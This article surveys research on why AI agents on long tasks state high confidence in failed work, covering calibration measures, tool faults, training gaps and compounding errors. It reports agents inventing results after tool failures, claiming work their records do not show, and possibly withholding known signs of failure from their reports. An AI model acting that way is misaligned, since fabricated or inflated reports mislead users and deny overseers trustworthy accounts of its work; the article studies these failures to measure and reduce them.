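# Distribution shift and miscalibration in AI agents on long tasks

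## What calibration and distribution shift mean for an agent on a long task

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web search, a database or a command line, and reads each result before choosing its next action. Agents now work alone on tasks of hundreds of steps, and they often state high confidence in work that fails. Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. When a well-calibrated agent gives runs a 70% chance of success, 70% of them succeed. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. This shift can cause miscalibration, because confidence that matched the success rate under the old conditions may not match it under the new ones.

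Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents tasks with real files and databases and made a tool fail partway through. In one run, the agent had to add up revenue, but a tool returned only half of the rows, with no error message. The agent summed those rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was 48,750.

Suppose the same fault occurs in a longer job, where the sum is step 40 of 120 in preparing a quarterly report. Every later table that uses the total is also wrong, but the agent delivers the report and gives a 90% probability that it is correct. The agent's trajectory is the full record of this attempt, including the instructions, actions, tool results and final answer. The job is a long-horizon task, meaning one that needs dozens to thousands of dependent steps.

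According to *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an agent can fail twice, once when a tool fails and again when the agent reports success without evidence. How often the second failure happens depends heavily on how the tool fails. Across the four agents Kaynar and colleagues tested, 38% of runs with a truncated result ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, compared with 15% of runs where the operating system refused access to a file. When access was refused, most agents reported that they could not finish. Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and builds on them. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the call at most once. The four agents did not include the strongest models of 2026, but even the best of them, DeepSeek-V4,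 stated a wrong answer as fact on 27% of the truncated results.

### Three kinds of shift

A system uses the information it has, x, to predict an outcome, y. When an agent forecasts its own success, x is the trajectory so far, and y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) sorts distribution shifts by which part of the relation between x and y changes.

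In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the chance of each outcome given the input, stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. For agents, *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to return formats, error states and empty values that are absent or rare in training. A truncated read can be a shift of this kind, because it would have produced a wrong total during training too but rarely occurred there.

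Label shift is a change in the base rate p(y), while successes and failures each look the same as before. For example, two hospitals may see a disease at different rates even though its symptoms are identical. Suppose an agent succeeded on half of its test tasks, and a company then gives it only bugs that the company's engineers gave up on, of which the agent fixes one in five. If successes and failures still look the same, a trajectory that justified 80% confidence in testing now justifies only 50%. At a base rate of one half, 80% confidence means that such a trajectory is four times as common among successes as among failures. The new base rate gives odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying these by four gives even odds.

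Concept shift changes p(y|x), so the same input leads to a different outcome. Lv and colleagues modified a calculation tool to multiply its input by 0.1 instead of 0.5, but kept its interface the same. An agent relying on the old rule would expect an input of 200 to return 100, but the tool now returns 20. In their experiment, the tool's description gave the new factor, so an agent that read it could adapt. If a provider made the same change without updating the description, the shift would be harder to detect because the trajectory would look the same as before even though the success rate had fallen.

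Agents face several of these shifts at once, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists tool interfaces that change over time, stored memories that go out of date, and contexts longer than any in training.

### Why an agent's shift differs from a classifier's

An agent's mistake becomes part of its later input, whereas a classifier's mistake on one patient's X-ray has no effect on the next patient's image. At step t, the agent has a history h, takes an action a, and receives an observation o, and its next history consists of all three. Lv and colleagues call the resulting shifts cascading because a disturbance at one step affects every later decision.

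In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole trajectory as a product with two factors per step: the probability that the agent chooses a given action, and the probability that the environment returns a given result. A change in any factor changes the distribution of all later histories, so a single fault in a tool can make the rest of the run unfamiliar. Even when every tool works as before, the agent can reach situations that no test covered if a developer updates the model or the model happens to make an odd choice.

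*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) illustrates this with two runs of one model on the same task, creating a project milestone from a data file. Both runs made the same choices for five steps. At step six, the failed run diverged by fetching a web page, then made 32 more calls off the successful path and stopped without writing the required file. This pair was chosen to illustrate a mechanism, but failed runs often continue after an error without recovering. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark with unreliable tools, 48.6% of failed runs kept calling tools intensively after the first error and never recovered, while 26.7% gave up early.

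### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

If an agent states 80% confidence of success on each of 100 runs and 50 succeed, its overconfidence, the mean stated confidence minus the success rate, is 0.30. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups runs with similar confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and success rate across groups, weighted by group size. Here all the runs fall into one group, so the ECE is |0.80 − 0.50| = 0.30.

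The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. For a stated probability of 0.8, each success contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. With 50 of each, the score is 0.34.

Discrimination is the ability to tell successful runs from failed ones. Neither number isolates it, and the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen successful run received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. In this example, every pair is tied at 80%, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is chance.

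If the agent instead states 50% on every run, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.25, while the AUROC stays at 0.5. The forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help someone decide which of the 100 runs to check. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant forecast equal to the base rate is always perfectly calibrated. By contrast, an agent that states 90% on every success and 80% on every failure gives badly inflated numbers, but anyone who knew this pattern could separate the successes from the failures without error.

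| Forecast on 100 runs, 50 of which succeed | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every run | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every run | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% on successes, 80% on failures | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.0 |

The Brier score combines the two qualities. Lin and colleagues cite Murphy's 1973 decomposition, in which the score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how well the forecast separates easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For the three rows of the table, this gives 0.09 − 0 + 0.25, 0 − 0 + 0.25, and 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25.

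The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states c, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at c = p. ECE lacks this property. If half the runs fail, a forecaster who knows exactly which ones will fail can still get a perfect ECE by stating 50% for every run.

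Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had an agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex review finished patches for 100 software tasks and estimate each patch's chance of success. Its estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the patches succeeded. Rescaling the estimates afterwards cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, with a confidence interval that includes chance. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, got a similar result with a method that computes confidence from features of the whole trajectory. Compared with the agent's own stated confidence, it cut the ECE from 0.66 to 0.03 on a set of expert-level exam questions, but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that an agent's confidence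 can be used to identify the runs that will fail.

### What the confidence is about

When an agent states 90% confidence, it can mean that an answer is correct, that a single step is correct, or that the whole task will succeed. Earlier research mostly studied confidence in answers. Kaddour and colleagues contrast the probability that a model knows something, such as the capital of France, with the probability that an agent succeeds at something, such as fixing a bug through a series of edits, commands and tests. In one of their examples, agents built on the same model gave a patch a 72% chance of success before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% once it was complete, but the patch failed.

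When an agent reports its confidence during a run, it can be unclear whether the number refers to the current step or the whole task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step of long web searches. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence went 70, 65, 60, 55, then jumped to 85, 90 and 95 once it found a promising page. Li and colleagues read the early numbers as judgements about lines of search that the agent soon abandoned. If this reading is right, the 55 at step four is poor evidence about whether the answer at step seven is correct.

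When a task requires every step to succeed, an agent should also be less confident in the whole task than in each step, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, and fails if any step fails. The task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so an agent that is correctly 99% confident in each step should still expect the task to fail.

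Even when an agent's step confidences are calibrated, their product can be the wrong confidence for the whole task, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed exactly when the same fair coin lands heads. An agent that states 50% for each step has perfect step calibration. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step instead succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the step forecasts are just as well calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. For two steps at 50% each, the chance that both succeed is (1 + ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation between them, and the step confidences alone don't determine ρ.

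Real agents complicate the calculation further because they can retry a failed call or go back and repair an error, so a failed step need not mean a failed task. The calculation also depends on what counts as a correct step. In the revenue run, the agent correctly added the rows it had received, so the sum was correct by a local standard. By a stricter standard, a step is correct only if the task can still succeed afterwards. Lin and colleagues point out that the step results do combine into the task result under the stricter standard, but nobody can observe during the run whether the task can still succeed.

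### Hallucination, overconfidence and overclaiming

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that neither the evidence available to the model nor the world supports. Overclaiming is reporting work at the end of a task that the agent's own trajectory shows it did not do, such as claiming to have read a file that it never opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by what the statement is checked against, which is the input or knowledge of the world for hallucination and the agent's record of tool calls for overclaiming. Their test for overclaiming does not require judging the agent's intent, and it applies whether the task went well or badly. An agent that fails and reports the failure accurately has not overclaimed.

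Overconfidence is a property of a set of forecasts. If an agent gives a run a 90% chance of success and the run fails, this alone doesn't show that the agent is overconfident, because about one in ten such runs should fail if the agent is well calibrated.

The revenue run doesn't fit these terms neatly. The agent did the sum it reported, and the rows it received supported the figure. If the tool had refused access and the agent had made up a total, that would be hallucination. If the agent had also said it checked the row count without doing so, that would be overclaiming. Kaynar and colleagues count the answer as a fabrication because they grade against the true total. They also built a monitor that compares an agent's answers with its tool outputs. On truncated results, it lowered the rate of such answers only from 38% to 32%, because comparing an answer with the trajectory reveals few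 errors when the trajectory itself is incomplete.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another borderline case, this one from real use. An agent tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command. Whether to call this overclaiming or a mistaken belief depends on how much one thinks the agent could have seen in its own records.

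### Three explanations

Researchers offer three explanations for confident failure on long tasks, and more than one may be true. Training data may contain too few rare situations, so an agent stays as confident in them as it learned to be in ordinary ones, even though that confidence is no longer justified. Over a long task, an agent's own actions may lead it into unfamiliar situations, because each action affects its next input. Training and grading may also reward agents for sounding confident at the end of a task, so they learn to report success whether or not their work supports it.

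These explanations lead to different predictions. If rare cases cause the problem, adding truncated reads to the training data should help with truncated reads, but it is an open question whether confidence trained on one set of tasks stays calibrated on another. If length causes it, the same agent should handle the same fault better in a short task than late in a long one. If rewards cause it, an agent may have usable information about its coming failure and leave it out of its report. Better data alone would not make that report honest. Choosing between these explanations requires a way to measure calibration while conditions change, and evidence on whether agents can foresee their own failures and whether their false reports reflect mistaken beliefs. It is also unclear whether anyone can estimate, before the agent is in use, how often the rarest faults will occur.

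## The view that training data lack the rare situations

If gaps in the training data are the cause, length matters only because a longer task has more steps at which something rare can happen. Suppose a fault, such as a tool returning half of the rows it should, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at each step, independently of the other steps. A task of n steps then contains the fault with probability 1 − 0.999^n, which is 2% for 20 steps, 10% for 100 and 39% for 500.

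Suppose also that the agent does everything else perfectly and always fails when this fault occurs. It then succeeds on 98% of 20-step tasks. If it learned its confidence from those tasks and states 98%, it is well calibrated on them. On 500-step tasks it succeeds 61% of the time, so the same 98% is 37 points too high, although no single step is harder.

There are also many kinds of rare situation. If 100 kinds of fault each occur independently once in 10,000 steps on average, 18% of 20-step tasks and 99% of 500-step tasks contain at least one. Real faults cluster. For example, a server that goes down for an hour makes every call in that hour fail. Clustering lowers the share of tasks affected, but the share still grows with task length.

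Training data can contain even fewer of these situations than ordinary use does. Standard supervised training, as Lv and colleagues describe it, draws every history from a successful run. Suppose a fault occurs in 2% of 20-step runs, and a demonstrator succeeds on 60% of runs without the fault but only 10% of runs with it. The fault then occurs in only 0.3% of the successful runs. An impossible task has no successful runs, so this filter removes every example of an agent correctly giving up.

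Short tests also contain few rare faults. In a test of 100 tasks with 20 steps each, the fault would occur in about two tasks, and an agent that always failed on it would lose about two points. Some recent benchmarks include failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) names MCP-Atlas, which runs tasks against live tool servers with real rate limits and format mismatches, and Gaia2, which gives each tool a random chance of failing. But an agent can have a good average on such a benchmark and still fail every time on one kind of fault.

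### Rare facts

Researchers have studied rare facts in training data for longer than rare situations. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews work on information that seldom appears in training text. The frequency of facts on the web roughly follows a power law, so a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. During training, each piece of text shifts a model's parameters a little, and the expected shift due to a fact is proportional to the fact's frequency. A rare fact therefore produces few, irregular shifts, which later training on common material can overwrite.

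Gaps in the training data would do little harm to calibration if models said they were unsure. According to Badhe and colleagues, models often make a fluent but wrong statement instead, because a likely generic phrase gives a lower average error in training than the correct but rare one. In one of their examples, a model has learned to expect anyone born in 18th-century France to be a peasant. They also cite a study of rare diseases in which open models missed about 60% of the diagnoses even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

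The survey's evidence is mixed. Larger models lose fewer rare facts, and post-training can make a model hedge on obscure questions or refuse to answer them, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Rare facts also differ from rare situations, because an agent can look up a fact it has identified as missing, but if it mistakes half a table for the whole table, nothing prompts it to look for the rest.

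### The OpenAgent experiments

Lv and colleagues tested the view on agents by training them only on clean cases and then changing one dimension at a time. Their problem setting, OpenAgent, has four dimensions of shift. The first is the user's request, which may include irrelevant chatter around the question. The second is the tools, whose names, rules or order of dependence can change. The third is the observations, such as when a tool returns an error or nothing at all. The fourth is the domain, where all three change together but the underlying logic of the task stays the same.

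The sandbox is a small simulated database of places in Beijing, with random strings as names and invented phone numbers so that a model can't answer from memory. Twelve tools each convert one kind of information into another. One returns the coordinates for a name and another returns the phone number for coordinates, so finding a phone number from a name takes two calls. Tasks take one to six steps. The training set has 6,050 samples and the test set has 880, and none of the test-time changes appears in training.

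Both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. One was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce demonstrated runs, and the other by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the tasks itself and receives a reward. 80% of the reward depended on a correct answer and 20% on the right format. In the unchanged sandbox, the supervised agent reached 82% accuracy and the agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 91%. The ranges in the table come from altering three tools in turn.

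| Change at test time | Supervised agent | Reinforcement-learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| A tool returns nothing | 46–62% | 50–69% |
| A tool returns an error | 46–61% | 54–76% |
| A tool names its replacement | 49–65% | 89–90% |
| Tools depend on each other in reverse order | 40% | 44% |

Every task was solvable because when one tool returned nothing or an error, another could do the same job. The agent trained with reinforcement learning was 4 to 8 points more accurate when the failed tool returned an explicit error message than when it returned nothing. The message made almost no difference to the supervised agent's accuracy.

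The two agents differed most when the feedback included an instruction. When a tool reported that it was out of service and named another, the reinforcement-learned agent switched with almost no loss. In a related test, a tool reported that its "mode" setting had to change from 2 to 3. The reinforcement-learned agent repeated the call with 3, while the supervised agent made up a meaning for the new mode and looked up an unrelated phone number.

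Neither agent coped with a reversed tool order. For example, a tool that took a phone number and returned a name in training took a name and returned a phone number in the test. The documentation gave the new order, but both agents often acted on the old one. Reinforcement learning evidently taught the agent to use feedback after a call, but not to plan around a structure it had never encountered.

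In the fatal-error test, a necessary tool failed and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to report that the task could not be done. The supervised agent did this in 0.2% of cases. In one run, it requested the distance between two points, received a message that the tool was unavailable, and reported that it had calculated the distance as 10,343.2 metres, as if the tool had returned a normal result.

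The agent trained with reinforcement learning usually noticed the problem. In one run it wrote that the distance tool seemed to be unavailable, proposed to assume a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise", and gave 10,000.0 as its answer. In another run it correctly refused. Lv and colleagues attribute the invented answers to a reward designed as if every problem had a solution, which suggests the rival explanation that training rewards a confident finish. The case is also consistent with a lack of data, since this agent, too, had never trained on an unsolvable task.

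Before either kind of training, the model refused in only 12.2% of the fatal-error cases, and supervised training on clean runs nearly eliminated refusal. No task needed more than six steps, so length can't explain these failures.

### Adding the missing situations

Lv and colleagues' remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, replaces 30% of the clean training data with altered runs of three kinds.

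For unexpected feedback, the procedure takes a successful run, inserts an anomalous reply, such as a notice that a value is out of date, after one of the agent's calls, and adds the corrective call that the agent should make next. The run then continues as before. For fatal errors, it inserts a failure that no other tool can fix and replaces the rest of the run with a refusal. For reworded tools, a language model rewrites the tools' names and descriptions so that an agent can't rely on familiar names. The supervised agent then trains on the mixture exactly as it did on the clean data.

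The refusal rate on fatal errors rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Lv and colleagues also trained agents on each kind of altered run alone to see which kinds were responsible. The first three columns of results show the change in accuracy from the unchanged sandbox, in percentage points. In the first test, a tool keeps its familiar name but its description forbids the old use.

| Added to the clean data | Familiar name, forbidden use | Tool names its replacement | Reversed order | Refusal on fatal errors |
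|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| All three kinds | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |

Training on each kind of altered run mainly fixed the corresponding failure. An agent that had practised recovering from errors still refused only 1.7% of the time when recovery was impossible. This strongly supports the view that training data lack the rare situations, because the improvements matched the data so closely. It also means that an agent may learn to handle one rare situation without learning anything about a similar one.

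The last row is a partial exception. The agent trained on reworded tools never saw a reversed order, yet the loss on reversed orders shrank from 28 points to about 11. Lv and colleagues think the agent learned to read tool descriptions instead of recognising names, which helps wherever the description states what has changed.

The size of these repairs is uncertain. Lv and colleagues' detailed results for the untreated agent imply a loss of about 25 points rather than 45 when a tool names its replacement, and about 43 points rather than 28 on reversed orders. The contrast on fatal errors is large enough that a discrepancy of this size would not change its meaning.

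An agent can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing tasks it could have solved. Lv and colleagues divide correct refusals by the number of unsolvable tasks, so an agent that refused everything would score 100%. They report no rate of needless refusals on solvable tasks, but their accuracy figures limit how common these could be. If the agent trained on all three kinds fell 5.3 points from the supervised agent's 82%, it still solved about 77% of the tasks in which a tool named its replacement. Wrong answers and needless refusals together made up the other 23%. The training therefore did not produce an agent that refuses whenever it sees an error, but it could have produced one that gives up too early on one task in ten.

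Lv and colleagues checked whether the artificial tools had caused the failures by replacing the distance tool with a live service that returns driving distances and retraining both agents. The same patterns appeared, including a refusal rate near zero for the supervised agent.

### Reinforcement learning and unseen environments

In OpenAgent, the agent trained with reinforcement learning kept 96% of its accuracy when the tasks changed from addresses to medical registration, while the agent trained with supervised learning kept 72%. But the medical version had the same twelve tools under new names. When other researchers moved agents between environments with different rules, the benefits of training shrank or turned into losses.

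Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two models, with three and seven billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively.

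Some transfers were much better than the average, and others did harm. Training on search questions raised the larger model's score in the shop from 29 to 47, which Xi and colleagues attribute to better search queries. Training in the grid world lowered the same model's score in the shop from 29 to 10. The grid world lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list. In this case the training data lacked situations where the agent must work out which actions are allowed, and these seem too ordinary to count as rare.

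In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training a model in one environment lowered its success in others more often than it raised it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of four environments and averaged the results over three runs. Training in the shop raised success there by 24 points but cut success in the household from 26% to 11%. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, raised success there by 36 points but cut success in the shop from 34% to 15%.

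Part of their design comes close to a direct test of coverage. Some runs began with supervised training on the shop, the household and a simulated laboratory, but not on Sokoban. When the model then trained on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, it lost 11% of its success rate in the shop, compared with 56% for a model without the supervised stage. But the supervised stage made performance on Sokoban, which it had not covered, more fragile. After reinforcement learning in the shop, success on Sokoban fell by 36% with the supervised stage and rose by 2% without it.

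Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, studied training in environments that are unfamiliar to the model. They used three puzzles drawn in text symbols, which small models find hard to predict, and measured both the success rate of single attempts and the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban raised single-attempt success from 16% to 26%, but success within eight attempts fell from 47% to 34%. The agent became better at one way of solving the puzzle and lost others. The same pattern appeared in most but not all of their tests.

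Chen and colleagues then added a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model learned to describe the puzzle's current state and predict the next one, using records of its own play with the true states filled in. Its single-attempt success rate reached 60%. The model had therefore lacked experience of how this environment responds to actions, including those that don't help solve the puzzle, as well as examples of winning.

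Success rates alone don't show whether these agents were overconfident. Xi and colleagues come closer to measuring this by having a language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the failed runs by cause. In SearchQA, guessing or fabrication accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. If unfamiliarity made agents invent answers, the second share should be clearly higher. Unfamiliar environments produce more failures, and so more invented answers in total, but on this evidence a failure in a familiar environment is about as likely to involve one.

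### Larger models and unlisted cases

Lv, Xi, Liu, Chen and their colleagues all trained models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Results with larger models suggest that the fatal-error finding doesn't apply to them unchanged. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Google's gemini-2.5-flash questions it could answer only with a tool, and made every tool result unusable. They counted a response as dishonest if it asserted a value the result did not support, or declined for a made-up reason. Under their main prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, none of the responses was dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value blacked out.

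This matches the difference that Kaynar and colleagues found between refused files and truncated results. Their experiment also shows that a stronger model isn't always safer. Across all kinds of fault, DeepSeek-V4 stated a wrong answer as fact in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19%, and Llama-3.1-8B in 26%, although DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost equally often.

Larger models, then, have trouble mainly with situations that look normal. Rarity alone doesn't predict this, because a refused file and a truncated table are both unusual in a run, yet agents handle the refused file far better. Results also differ between cases of truncation. In Sethi and colleagues' test, truncation cut off the requested value and left a visible gap, and only 3.5% of responses were dishonest. In Kaynar and colleagues' test, it left a shorter but plausible table, and 38% of answers were wrong.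 A defender of the view can answer that error messages are common in the code and documentation that models learn from, whereas text in which someone doubts a successful result is scarce. That may be right, but testing it would require counts from these models' training data.

A second result from Sethi and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the view. They added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to declare the retrieval either OK or FAILED before it answered. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9% with no retraining. The model could evidently already recognise most of the unusable retrieval results, so missing training data can explain, at most, why it was not in the habit of checking before it answered.

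The more general objection is that no data set can include every rare case. In the earlier example, 100 kinds of fault each arise once in 10,000 steps. If developers find 90 of them and eliminate them through training, the other ten together still arise once in 1,000 steps, and 39% of 500-step tasks contain at least one. Because nobody thought of these ten, the agent's tests don't include them either, and its confidence will not account for them.

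Those who hold the view reply that training need not include every case, because sufficiently varied training teaches recovery in general. Liu and colleagues offer some support. They inserted irrelevant details, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, into half of the training runs. With these details, success in the shop after training on Sokoban was 25% instead of 15%, still short of the original 34%. The details described no rare situation. They only made the agent pick out what mattered from a longer description, and this skill carried over to the shop. But varied training does not guarantee improvement. Xi and colleagues' larger model scored 38 in the shop after training on the crafting game, and 23 after further training in the grid world.

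The best result for the reply comes from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, in which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to learn from its own failures. In each training trial, the agent had up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, it wrote down what had gone wrong. Earlier attempts also earned credit for success on later ones, so the training rewarded failures that revealed something useful. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on four types of household task and tested it on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. The new method succeeded on 81% of the cooling tasks and 50% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58% and 36% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

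The two new types of task were in the same simulated household, so this is a smaller change than Xi and colleagues' move from a grid world to a shop. The method's advantage also depended on repeated attempts. In the online shop, the agent succeeded on 68% of first attempts, compared with 73% for the best ordinary method, and did better only on the second and third. Each attempt restarted from the same point. An agent that gets a strange result at step 400 of a real task, after sending messages and changing records, often can't start again.

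## The view that long tasks create their own unfamiliar situations

An agent can also cause a strange result at step 400 through its own earlier mistake. Suppose it saves a file in the wrong folder at step 40. Its later searches for that file return nothing, although every tool works as it did in training. The agent learned from runs in which people or models saved the file in the right place, so those runs don't show how to deal with the empty search. Adding tool faults to the training data would not prepare the agent for this, because no tool failed.

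### Why one mistake can lead to many

Researchers studied this problem long before anyone built agents from language models. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying a teacher's recorded actions, such as a driver's steering. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations its teacher visits. If the learner stayed in those situations, it would make εT mistakes on average over T steps. But its first mistake can take it somewhere the teacher never went, where it has no recorded actions to copy, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. The number of mistakes can therefore grow as εT². Ross and colleagues credit this result to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell.

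For example, suppose the learner errs on average once in 1,000 steps in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. It gets an average of 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

How bad this gets depends on whether the learner's mistakes can be corrected. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches by itself, its extra loss compared with the teacher is at most uTε. When the teacher could get back on course in a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. When an action can't be undone, such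 as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the extra loss can again grow quadratically.

DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues propose, collects corrections in the situations the learner reaches by itself. The learner first trains on the teacher's recordings. It then acts, and the teacher gives the right action for each situation that comes up. The learner trains again on the old data plus these corrections, and the cycle repeats. In Lv and colleagues' perturbation training, by contrast, the designers choose which faults to add. DAgger finds the learner's actual mistakes, but it needs a teacher who can give the right action partway through a task that has already gone wrong.

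In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the dependence on length can disappear even without such corrections. Their learner trains with logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the action the teacher took. They assume that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner can in principle copy the teacher exactly. The table gives their upper bounds on how far the learner falls short of the teacher for a given number of recorded runs.

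| | One set of parameters for all steps | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward stays the same at any length | No growth with length | Proportional to length |
| Every step can earn its own reward | Proportional to length | Proportional to length squared |

The analysis treats each run as a whole. A learner that gives high probability to the teacher's entire run rarely departs from it, so it makes few first mistakes that could compound. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that copying worked as well over long runs as over short ones. But if the teacher acts partly at random and every step earns a reward, error can again grow quadratically with the length of the run.

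Language models meet some of these conditions, since they train with logarithmic loss and use the same parameters at every step. But the people whose text they learn from don't always act the same way, and probably no model can copy them exactly. Many agents also go through reinforcement learning, which exposes them to situations that their own mistakes create. Theory therefore doesn't settle how much an agent's mistakes compound.

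### The horizon formula

The simplest model of a long task has no compounding at all. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and fails the task at its first mistake. It completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99 can complete a 69-step task with a 50% success rate, and raising p to 0.999 extends this to 693 steps. For a 90% success rate, the same accuracies allow only 10 and 105 steps.

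*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. Raising p from 90% to 91% lengthens the 50% horizon by less than one step, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35 steps.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first.

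### Self-conditioning

In the main task, the model keeps a running sum. It receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets a word, looks up its number, adds that number to the total and states the new total. The model needs no plan and no outside knowledge, so it can fail only in carrying out the steps.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without any mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, this would have taken 69 turns at a constant accuracy of 99%.

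Earlier mistakes can't explain this short horizon, because a run counts as a success only until its first mistake, and its history is clean up to that point. Part of the reason may be that the first turn is easier, since adding a number to zero takes no arithmetic. The effect of earlier mistakes appears in a different measure, which counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell in later turns.

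The model's accuracy could have fallen because its context was getting longer or because the context contained more and more errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any loss since the first turn is due to length. Smaller models lost accuracy in this condition, but the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

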